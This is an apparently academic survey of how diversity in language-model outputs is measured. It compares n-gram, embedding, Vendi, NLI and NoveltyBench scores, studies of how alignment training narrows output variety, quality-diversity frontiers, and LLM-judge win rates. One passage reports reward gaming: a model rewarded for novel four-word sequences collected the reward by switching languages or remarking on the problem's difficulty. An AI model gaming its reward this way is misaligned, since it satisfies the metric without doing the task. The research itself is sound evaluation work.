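The table shows each score's Spearman correlation with temperature and with the high or low content label. "N-gram cosine" compares counts of n-grams in two responses. BERT-STS is a neural network trained on human ratings of sentence similarity, and Sentence-BERT is a sentence encoder. Each score except distinct-n and the human ratings is the average similarity between pairs of responses, with the sign reversed.

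| Score | Temp.: stories | Temp.: replies | Temp.: prompts | Content: stories | Content: replies | Content: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| N-gram cosine | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| BERT-STS | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
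| Human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracked temperature best, or tied for best, in all three tasks, and tracked it better than people did. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, and that n-gram counts detect such changes better than people do. If they are right, a high correlation with temperature is not evidence that a score measures content.

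In the content test, the human ratings correlated best with the label, and the n-gram scores correlated poorly. Because the label has only two values, a score without ties would reach a correlation of only about 0.87 even if it separated the two groups perfectly. The human result of 0.85 on stories is therefore close to the maximum.

With the best possible cut-off, distinct-n sorted 77% of story sets, 67% of reply sets and 68% of prompt sets into the right group, where guessing would get 50%. Human ratings got 95%, 81% and 89%. The best neural score came much closer to the human ratings than distinct-n did, trailing them by 5 points on stories, 2 on replies and 7 on prompts.

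Tevet and Berant also released a larger collection, McDiv, with about 6,000 sets. Half of them form a harder subset, which they chose so that distinct-n would have no correlation with the label. On this subset, where wording no longer reveals the label, BERTScore's correlation on stories fell from 0.60 to 0.35, while Sentence-BERT's fell only from 0.75 to 0.63.

In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) point out that the low-diversity sets in the test's harder subset paraphrase one specific, often dramatic ending. Language models assign such endings lower probability than typical responses, so a score can reflect this difference instead of diversity. The paper's own score measures how unpredictable the last response is to a base model given all the others, weighted by how plausible the responses are individually. Its classification accuracy was 3 to 17 percentage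 points lower than Sentence-BERT's, depending on the task, and a larger base model did not close the gap.

### Distances between sentence vectors

Sentence-BERT's result is the main argument for embedding diversity. An encoder e turns each output into a vector, and training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For K outputs,

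embedding diversity = average of 1 − cos(e(yᵢ), e(yⱼ)) over all pairs i < j.

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) halves this number to keep it between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.3 in that paper would be 0.6 by the formula above.

The result depends on the encoder. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes embeddings as a mix of meaning and style, with no interpretable dimensions and millions of models to choose from. It therefore fixed a list of several similarity measures in advance. An encoder can also place the two drug sentences close together because they share a topic. Irrelevant or noisy text raises the score, so Guo and colleagues say texts should meet a basic standard of quality first.

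Even with a perfect encoder, the average distance between outputs becomes less sensitive to added variety as variety grows. Suppose the outputs fall into m groups of equal size, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups. The average distance, including each output's distance to itself, is then 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94. The average can also hide duplicates, because a few clusters of identical outputs barely change it when all the other outputs are far apart.

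Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 ways of turning vectors into a score. They built datasets that varied in one property at a time (the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were) and checked whether each score moved in the right direction. Several alternatives beat average pairwise distance, the most common choice, on all three properties. Graph Entropy, which first connects the vectors into a graph, did best overall. But each dataset had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for ten answers to one prompt.

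### The Vendi score

The Vendi score measures diversity as an effective number of different outputs. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) takes the idea from ecology, where a forest with ten equally common species counts as having ten species, and a forest dominated by one species counts as having little more than one.

The calculation starts with an n × n table K of similarities between the n outputs, with 1 on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n are never negative and add up to 1, so they can play the part of the species' shares. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

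Vendi score = exp(−(λ₁·ln λ₁ + … + λₙ·ln λₙ)), with 0·ln 0 taken as 0.

Suppose a model tells three jokes. The first two have similarity s, and the third has similarity 0 with both. The eigenvalues are then (1 + s)/3, (1 − s)/3 and 1/3.

| Similarity s of the first two jokes | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 | 2.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.60, 0.07, 0.33 | 2.35 |
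| 1 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 1.89 |

The last row has two different jokes, but the score is below 2 because one of them makes up two thirds of the outputs.

The Vendi score is sensitive to duplicates that average dissimilarity can miss. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules and found one that ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but least diverse by the Vendi score. It had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family in which some versions give more weight to rare items and others to duplicates, much like the Rényi entropies that Srivastava used.

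The Vendi score depends on a similarity function that someone has to choose, so the formula alone doesn't ensure that it measures variety in meaning. Friedman and Dieng also scored image captions, using n-gram overlap as the similarity. Five captions written by different people for the same picture scored 4.88 on average, close to the maximum of 5. With that similarity function, the Vendi score measures variety in wording. Like n-gram scores, it rates random noise as diverse.

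### Contradiction and entailment

Natural language inference (NLI) models can detect the contradiction in the drug example. They take two texts and predict whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses these predictions to measure how diverse a chatbot's responses are. In the simplest version, a contradicting pair adds 1 to the score, a neutral pair adds 0 and an entailing pair subtracts 1. If the model classifies the pairs correctly, the drug sentences raise the score and paraphrases lower it.

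This approach is weak because most different answers don't contradict each other. An NLI model would label two stories about unrelated people neutral, so ten original stories would score 0, while a chatbot that alternated between "yes" and "no" would score well above that. NLI models are also usually trained on pairs of short texts, which makes their predictions less reliable for answers several paragraphs long.

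### Counting answers that a user would find different

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as functionally equivalent unless someone who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same story.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The team wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa". GPT-4o selected the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT, choosing prompts that allow many good answers. On a sample of 100, its selection agreed with human labels 85% of the time.

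To count different answers automatically, the team labelled 1,100 pairs as equivalent or not and fine-tuned a small language model, DeBERTa, on 1,000 of them. A program then compares each of a model's ten answers, in order, with a random member of every group found so far. It puts the answer in the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The Distinct score is the final number of groups.

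A second score, utility, also takes quality into account. It imagines a user who asks for another answer with probability p after each one. If uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, then

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · [v₁ + p·v₂ + … + p^(k−1)·v_k],

where vᵢ is uᵢ for a new kind of answer and 0 for a repeat. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8. With ten answers, a model that repeated one perfect answer would have a utility of 2.24, and ten different perfect answers would have 10.

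They tested 20 chat models at temperature 1. These are some of the results:

| Model | Distinct (out of 10) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Small models tended to give more varied answers than large ones from the same family, with exceptions such as GPT-4o, which had a higher Distinct score than GPT-4o mini. The 1-billion-parameter Llama had the highest Distinct score of all, but its answers were so poor that its utility was lower than GPT-4o's.

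Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts, and their answers as a group were more varied than those of most models. When Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro were shown their earlier answers and had to give a different one, they roughly matched the human group. These models could therefore produce that variety but rarely did so in independent samples. It is less clear whether they should. Zhang and colleagues note that one person asked repeatedly for the best car will keep giving the same answer, and that only a group will name many cars.

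### Results from 2026 and the return of the judge

Research from 2026 extends these results to newer models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) ran five commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on part of NoveltyBench's ChatGPT prompts. None of them was the most diverse on every prompt. Together, they covered about as wide a range of answers as 18 open models, with longer and better answers but lower uniqueness. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) changed the context in the prompt, which raised the Distinct score of every model it tested. GPT-4o mini's score rose by 28%.

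The evidence that more capable models are less varied is weaker than the 2025 table suggests. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.32 between NoveltyBench utility and a test of general knowledge and reasoning. With about 24 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The correlation was −0.59 for another benchmark, which measures embedding diversity.

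Wang and colleagues applied NoveltyBench's grouping to answers from Llama-3-8B before and after alignment training. The base model gave an average of 8.13 different answers out of ten and the aligned model 2.58, but the average quality score rose from 1.28 to 7.62. Part of the base model's variety may therefore come from answers that are bad in different ways.

All these numbers depend on the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier, which is in effect a small language-model judge. Zhang and colleagues report its agreement with human labels on 100 test pairs as 79% in their main text and 71% in the appendix. The grouping procedure can magnify the classifier's mistakes, because it compares each new answer with several groups and a single false match puts the answer in the wrong one. If the classifier wrongly matched different answers 20% of the time, independently, ten answers that were all different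 would score only about 5.5 on average. Some models score higher than that, so the real error rate on clearly different answers must be below 20%, but a Distinct score is still not an exact count of different answers.

Khoriaty and colleagues add that if a new diversity score agrees with NoveltyBench's labels, this may only show that two models agree. The same concern applies to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, which used a language model to rate diversity because human ratings are expensive and tend to reflect quality as well as diversity. NoveltyBench's utility score relies on two more models. A reward model grades the answers, and GPT-4's grades set the scale.

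The prompts are another limitation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes them as deliberately simple, with short answers that leave little room for variation, so it adds longer tasks.

### When counting n-grams is the right choice

N-gram scores are still better for measuring variety in wording. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a Fields Medal winner. Among the answers that named Maryam Mirzakhani and the one that named Terence Tao, most began with "One person who won the Fields Medal is". An equivalence classifier should treat the two names as different answers and ignore the shared opening. An n-gram count detects the repetition, and a list of the most frequent n-grams shows the repeated phrase. Such counts are therefore useful for detecting templates, stock phrases and favourite words.

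Schapiro and colleagues give an example in which a word count revealed repetition that an embedding score missed. They asked models for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scored each list by the average embedding distance between its words. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but 39 of the 40 lists they examined from it included "quasar". In five pairs of models, the instruction-tuned versions scored higher on average than the base models (81.4 against 77.4) but used only 97 different words on average across 40 lists, compared with 296 for the base models. The embedding score did not detect this repetition because it compared words only within each list.

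Counting n-grams also takes little compute, does not depend on a classifier's training data, and gives the same result to anyone who uses the same settings. The choice of score may matter little when the change in diversity is large. When Khoriaty and colleagues compared training stages of OLMo-2-7B, their own score, an n-gram score and an embedding score all showed a loss of diversity.

Using an n-gram score as a training target is riskier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded a model for four-word sequences that did not appear in its other answers. The model often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. It matched the quality of a model trained with a semantic classifier but did much worse on NoveltyBench. NoveltyBench also uses a classifier, which somewhat favours the model trained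 with one, but the language switching is a failure regardless of the benchmark.

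## What diversity scores show about alignment training

Studies of alignment training have reported falls in diversity, rises, and both at once, though people often say that it makes language models less diverse. The studies differ in whether they compare the aligned model with the base model or with a model that has only had SFT, whether they score wording or meaning, and whether they include wrong or incoherent outputs, which add unwanted variety.

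### RLHF compared with SFT in 2023

Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from 2023, to summarise Reddit posts. They used SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries, then RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human choices between summaries. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method uses the same reward model as RLHF but leaves the SFT model unchanged.

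To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They computed EAD, embedding diversity and an NLI score, both for summaries of the same post (per-input) and for sets of one summary per post (across-input).

Per-input EAD and embedding diversity were much lower after RLHF than after SFT, and across-input diversity was slightly lower. On these two scores, best-of-16 sampling had at least as much across-input diversity as SFT, so choosing summaries by reward can't fully explain the fall. Kirk and colleagues took the lower across-input diversity as evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. They found the same trends in OPT models of five sizes.

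The NLI score did not differ meaningfully between the methods. This is weak evidence that the content remained varied, because different summaries of a post rarely contradict each other.

A first test on instruction following found no meaningful differences on any diversity score. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the scores were at fault, because they suit outputs of about a sentence and RLHF models tend to write longer answers. The evidence for the sharp fall therefore comes from short summaries.

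They also tried to preserve diversity by strengthening the KL penalty. Quality fell, as expected, but so did per-input diversity. This is puzzling because the exact solution to the RLHF objective approaches the SFT model, whose outputs are more diverse, as the penalty grows. Either the trend would have reversed at larger penalties, or training never reached the exact solution.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

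Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from one base model. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarisation, maths, programming and story writing.

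Apart from the base model, the checkpoints belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. The table shows how much per-input embedding diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

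| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct models ended up with little more than a third of the base model's diversity. By the Vendi score, 16 outputs from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct outputs, and 16 from the final models to about 1.8. The Instruct line lost more diversity at SFT than at DPO on average, and DPO removed more than SFT on only six of the 15 tasks, although Karouzos and colleagues describe the line as collapsing at DPO.

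The six RL-Zero models kept their diversity, but they are limited evidence that reinforcement learning can preserve it, because this training changed the models much less and they missed most of the improvements that the other two lines made. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, they got between 50% and 61% right at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time.

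The shared temperature of 0.6 makes the losses in the table look slightly smaller. The base model's embedding diversity was 0.32 at that temperature, compared with 0.37 at its recommended settings.

### Why wording became more varied while meaning became less so

The scores diverge most on the story prompts. From the base model to the final Think model, embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models express the same content in varied words. A simpler explanation is that the base model repeated itself within its stories, which lowers a pooled score such as EAD even if the stories differ from one another.

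The study does not report repetition within single outputs, but its EAD scores are strong evidence of it. EAD is averaged over sequences of one to five tokens. In ordinary prose, almost every sequence of four or five tokens occurs only once, so those two lengths alone should bring the average to about 0.4. The base model's 0.23 is possible only if long sequences recurred often. The 16 stories' embeddings were far apart, so the stories can't have shared most of these sequences, and most of the repetition was probably within individual stories. Each output could be up to 32,768 tokens long, which left plenty of room for loops.

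The effect of temperature is further evidence of repetition, because models loop more at low temperatures. Switching the base model to its recommended settings raised its EAD on stories by about half, from 0.23 to 0.36, but its embedding diversity by only 9%. Between the base model and the final Think model, EAD rose on ten tasks but fell on five, including short news summaries, where it dropped from 0.67 to 0.59. Repetition therefore probably explains most of the rise on stories. Computing distinct-n within each story would show whether it does.

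The team computed the embedding score with all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default processes only the first 384 tokens of a text. The stories averaged about 700 words across all models, so unless the team changed that setting, the score mostly compared their openings. The drop from 0.54 to 0.20 is still large, but it may not reflect the diversity of whole plots.

Repetition also makes the win rate less impressive. GPT-4.1 mini, the judge, preferred the final Think model's stories to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. If many of the base model's stories repeated themselves, a story would usually win just by being readable.

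### Why data and method are hard to separate

Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training data. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT data was about as large but came from more sources. If QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote alike, a model trained to imitate them would also write more uniformly.

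But Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. Diversity fell by 62% in the first round of SFT and recovered to 38% below the base model in the second, so the −38 in the table is the net result of both rounds. The second round may have increased diversity because its data was broader, or because retraining an already narrow model on almost any different data would make its outputs more diverse. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

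The DPO results have the same problem. The Instruct line lost more diversity at this stage, but it also had more beforehand, and its preference data included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models, which Think's data did not. To isolate the effect of the data, someone would have to start from one checkpoint, keep the method fixed and change only the examples. Karouzos and colleagues leave such a test to future work.

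They tested the effect of output format separately, since only Think models write out their reasoning before answering. They made these models answer directly by inserting an empty reasoning section, and they report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their results for summaries contradict this. For Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. The news summaries also became much worse, winning 50% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 98%, so some of the recovered variety may have been bad writing. On the other 12 tasks, the diversity score changed by less than 0.06.

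### How much of the lost variety was mistakes

Where answers can be checked, researchers can score the correct ones separately. Karouzos and colleagues did this on six tasks and found that the proportion of lost diversity due to removing mistakes varied widely. These are the embedding scores for two of the tasks:

| Task and model | All outputs | Correct outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K): base | 0.172 | 0.135 |
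| School maths (GSM8K): Think | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Programming (HumanEval): base | 0.411 | 0.123 |
| Programming (HumanEval): Instruct | 0.093 | 0.091 |

When only correct solutions are compared, most of the diversity gap remains in school maths, so the tuned model did use a narrower range of explanations there. In programming, nearly all of the gap disappears. However, the correct-only score covers only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. The base model solved few of the programming problems, probably the easiest ones, where correct programs tend to look alike. The table may therefore understate how varied the base model's correct programs would be on harder problems.

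Variety among correct answers is useful for voting, a way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Voting works better if the samples don't all make the same mistake. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% right on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting over 16 samples improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

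### Effective semantic diversity

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built the quality requirement into the score. Their effective semantic diversity counts only outputs that are good enough and treats outputs with the same meaning as duplicates. In its simplest form, for K outputs to one prompt,

effective semantic diversity = number of different meanings among valid outputs / K.

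It is hard to decide automatically whether two outputs mean the same thing, but programs can be compared by running them. Shypula and colleagues took 108 competitive programming problems and removed the task from each, leaving only a description of the input, such as a list of tuples with four numbers each. The model could write any function that accepted this input. They sampled 32 programs per prompt and ran each one on a set of test inputs. A program was valid if it returned something on every input without an error, and two valid programs were equivalent if they returned the same result on every input.

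This test doesn't need a language model as judge, and variable names and coding style don't affect the result. But its standard of quality is low enough that a function that returns its first input unchanged would pass.

A made-up example shows why a tuned model can do better on this score although its working programs repeat one another more often:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid programs out of 32 | 6 | 24 |
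| Different behaviours among them | 6 | 12, each occurring twice |
| Effective semantic diversity | 6/32 = 0.19 | 12/32 = 0.38 |
| Share of valid pairs that differ | 100% | 96% |

The base model never repeats a working program, but it produces so few that 32 samples from the tuned model contain twice as many different working programs as 32 from the base model.

The real results followed this pattern. Shypula and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models with versions that other teams had tuned by SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. No program can check the meaning of a story, so GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. The table shows the effect of further preference training (DPO or reinforcement learning) compared with SFT alone. The numbers are Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, and values above 0.8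 count as large.

| Score | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| N-gram diversity (EAD) | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Diversity by a neural model, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |

When Shypula and colleagues compared only valid programs, preference-trained models had lower semantic diversity than SFT models (d = −1.31). The preference-trained models scored higher overall because more of their programs were valid. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of this advantage, since the gain from DPO alone was small enough to be chance (p = 0.27).

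The exact formulas make these gains less clear-cut. The simple count is unsuitable for comparing sets of different sizes, so Shypula and colleagues also defined a version that averages over pairs of programs. In the printed formula, a pair scores 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise. A working program paired with a broken one therefore counts as diverse. If half of 32 programs crash and the other half all do the same thing, the score is 0.52, but if all 32 work and do the same thing, it is 0. Increasing the share of working programs from 10% to 50% would raise the score from about 0.18 to 0.5 without adding any new behaviour.

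The story formula doesn't reward failures, but it counts quality twice because it multiplies the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality of each. A model that doubled its quality from 0.4 to 0.8 and halved the dissimilarity of its stories would still double its score. A user who weighed quality and dissimilarity differently might reasonably conclude that the model had become worse.

### How the three studies fit together

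The three studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because they measured different quantities. In this table, "narrower" and "wider" refer to variety of meaning for a given prompt:

| Comparison | All outputs | Good outputs only | Different good outputs per sample drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: SFT to RLHF, summaries | Narrower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Karouzos and colleagues: base to final models, maths and code | Narrower | Narrower, by a varying amount | Not measured |
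| Shypula and colleagues: SFT to preference training, programs | Narrower | Narrower | Wider |

The middle columns describe the model's habits, and all three studies support the view that alignment training narrows them. The last column describes what a user gets from a fixed number of samples. A tuned model can do better on this measure if the SFT or base model it is compared with often produces invalid outputs. This advantage should shrink as those models produce fewer of them.

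N-gram scores do not settle the question. EAD fell in Kirk and colleagues' summaries and in Shypula and colleagues' programs, but rose in both newer studies of stories. Shypula and colleagues computed EAD on pairs of stories, so loops within a story would lower their score for weaker models too.

All three studies also measured what models do when the prompt doesn't ask for anything unusual. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish this default behaviour from steerability, the ability to adopt another perspective on request. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always rewarding one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. Because they chose which side to reward, they could hold the questions fixed and vary only the method and the amount of training.

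Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on almost all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these cases, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of their ability to switch sides on request and left their default preference mostly intact. A low diversity score can therefore occur when a model strongly favors one side by default or when it has lost the ability to take the other, and sampling repeatedly from a neutral prompt can't distinguish these cases.

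In these experiments, a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse, as one would expect from the RLHF objective. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite pattern for diversity. One possible reason for the difference is that multiple-choice questions have few answers, so Dierking and colleagues could calculate the reward and the penalty exactly, while Kirk and colleagues had to estimate both from sampled summaries. The two studies also measured different things, so their results may not actually conflict.

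### The quality-diversity frontier

Comparing models at a single temperature also doesn't show whether a new method does better than an existing one would at a different temperature, because each model's quality and diversity change with temperature. Suppose an existing method scores 7.0 for quality and 0.30 for diversity at temperature 1, and a new one scores 6.5 and 0.40. If the existing method scores 6.6 and 0.40 at temperature 1.2, then raising its temperature gives the same diversity as the new method and slightly higher quality.

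One setting dominates another if it scores at least as high on both quality and diversity, and higher on one of them. The settings that no other setting dominates form the quality-diversity frontier. A method improves on existing ones only if it adds points to this frontier.

Alignment training could in theory amount to a change of temperature. Suppose people's preferences depended only on how likely the starting model was to give an answer, with reward r = a·log p₀(y), where a is a positive constant. The exact solution to the RLHF objective, which is proportional to p₀·exp(r/β), would then be proportional to p₀^(1 + a/β). Sampling at temperature T raises probabilities to the power 1/T, so the trained model would be the starting model at temperature 1/(1 + a/β), applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. With a = β, that temperature is 0.5. The model would look less diverse at the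 usual settings, but a higher temperature would undo the change completely. Real preferences also depend on whether an answer is correct or useful, so real training can move the whole curve.

An older approach combines quality and diversity in a single number. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Alihosseini, Montahaei and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) estimates how far a model's outputs are from the distribution of real text. This works when the aim is to imitate a dataset, but an assistant has no dataset to match.

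In *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), Caccia and colleagues introduced temperature sweeps, which sample from each model at many temperatures and compare the resulting curves of quality against diversity. At the time, many papers reported that generative adversarial networks produced better sentences than ordinary language models, often without checking diversity. In the full sweeps, the ordinary models had the better trade-off between quality and diversity on every metric studied.

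A sweep still requires good measures. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used a sweep to compare ScratchGAN, a newer adversarial model, with an ordinary model. ScratchGAN did slightly better on a measure based on embeddings, but scores based on language models suggested that the ordinary model's samples were more diverse.

Wang and colleagues evaluated their own method, BACo, with whole curves. BACo generates each answer with two models, a base model and its aligned version, and switches between them at word boundaries. In the best variant, the aligned model supplies the next token if its top choice is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model supplies the token if the probability of its own top choice is below a threshold. The base model writes more of the text as the threshold rises, so varying the threshold traces a curve, as varying the temperature does.

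The comparison of the methods' curves used 11 diversity scores and two quality scores, one of them from a reward model. Coverage is the area under a method's curve, and dominance is the share of the overall frontier that the method contributes. Nudging is an earlier method in which an aligned model inserts tokens into a base model's text.

| Method | Coverage, wording | Coverage, meaning | Dominance, wording | Dominance, meaning |
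|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, varying temperature | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Aligned model, varying temperature | 0.269 | 0.104 | 49.0% | 29.2% |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 | 24.9% | 40.5% |

The base model and the aligned model both contribute to the frontier, so each achieves some results that the other can't match at any temperature. This is evidence that alignment training does more than lower the temperature. The aligned model's 49% for wording is misleading, however. Wang and colleagues attribute it to very high temperatures, at which the model writes long, poor texts that n-gram scores count as diverse.

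BACo's curve has greater coverage than its rivals', but the rule for switching seems to matter less than the mixing itself. On NoveltyBench, switching at random gave a coverage of 0.451, compared with 0.474 for the best rule. The rule made more difference to variety of meaning, where it raised coverage from 0.409 to 0.452.

Four annotators also compared BACo with the aligned model. On NoveltyBench, they found BACo's sets of answers more diverse for 79% of prompts. The reward model gave the two systems nearly identical quality scores (5.85 for BACo and 5.93 for the aligned model), but the annotators rated BACo's quality at 4.04 out of 5 and the aligned model's at 2.83. The annotators' ratings favour BACo, but they also mean the quality axis of some of these plots did not show a difference that was obvious to people.

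Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, also compared curves and added confidence intervals. They joined the lower layers of an aligned model to the upper layers of its base model and varied the point where the two met. For comparison, they ran each original model at temperatures from 0 to 2. Quality stayed fairly stable up to temperature 1 and then dropped sharply. They compared the curves by hypervolume, the area of the plot that a method's points dominate above a fixed minimum.

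With LLaMA 2, the merged models dominated a much larger area than either original model. For translations scored by variety of meaning, the areas (in thousandths) were 17.6 for the merged models, 7.7 for the aligned model and 7.1 for the base model. With Qwen 2.5, the merged models' area was about the same as the base model's (11.5 against 12.0), and the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

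The comparison also favoured merging in two ways. Sumita and colleagues prompted every model in plain text, without the chat format that aligned models are trained to use, and the aligned Qwen model did worse than its base model as a result. They tested 31 merged versions of LLaMA 2 but only 11 temperatures. Adding points to a curve can increase its hypervolume but never reduce it, so testing more settings gave merging an advantage unrelated to the quality of its outputs.

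## From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

Such comparisons often use a language-model judge to measure quality. When researchers rank methods by win rate, the order can depend on the judge's prompt, the treatment of ties and the choice of opponent.

### From two answers to a verdict

The judge's template contains the prompt, the two answers, labelled A and B, and instructions on what to look for and how to reply. In *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, Wei, He and colleagues (2024) define a judge as a language model combined with a particular template. They found that the template significantly affected how well a judge performed.

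The judge's reply can take several forms. The simplest is a letter, A or B, sometimes with a third option for a tie. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, in which the judge writes its own answer to the prompt before giving a verdict on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. AlpacaEval uses the probability that the judge assigns to each label (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, A gets 0.8 of a win.

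To counter position bias, Arena-Hard swaps the answers in a second call, while AlpacaEval randomises their order, according to its package page, PyPI's *AlpacaEval*. Both procedures give the same win rate on average, but using a single call per prompt adds noise. With two calls and letter verdicts, an answer wins if the judge chooses it both times. If the judge chooses whichever answer comes first in each call, the prompt counts as a tie.

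A program then converts the result for each prompt into a score v, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. For n prompts,

win rate = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

How ties are counted can change a system's win rate considerably. Suppose system A wins on 40 prompts, loses on 30 and ties on 30. Its win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 57% if ties are dropped, and 40% if only outright wins count. A reader who sees only the 40% figure could easily conclude that A lost more often than it won.

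### Sampling error

A win rate would change somewhat if the team drew a different set of prompts of the same kind. The standard error estimates by how much:

SE = √( [(v₁ − w)² + … + (vₙ − w)²] / [n(n − 1)] ),

where w is the win rate. Without ties, this is almost exactly √(w(1 − w)/n). A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a win rate of 50%, that is 3.5 points for the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, 4.4 points for the 500 in Arena-Hard, and 11 points for a set of 80. A method that wins 55% of comparisons on 80 prompts may therefore be no better than its opponent.

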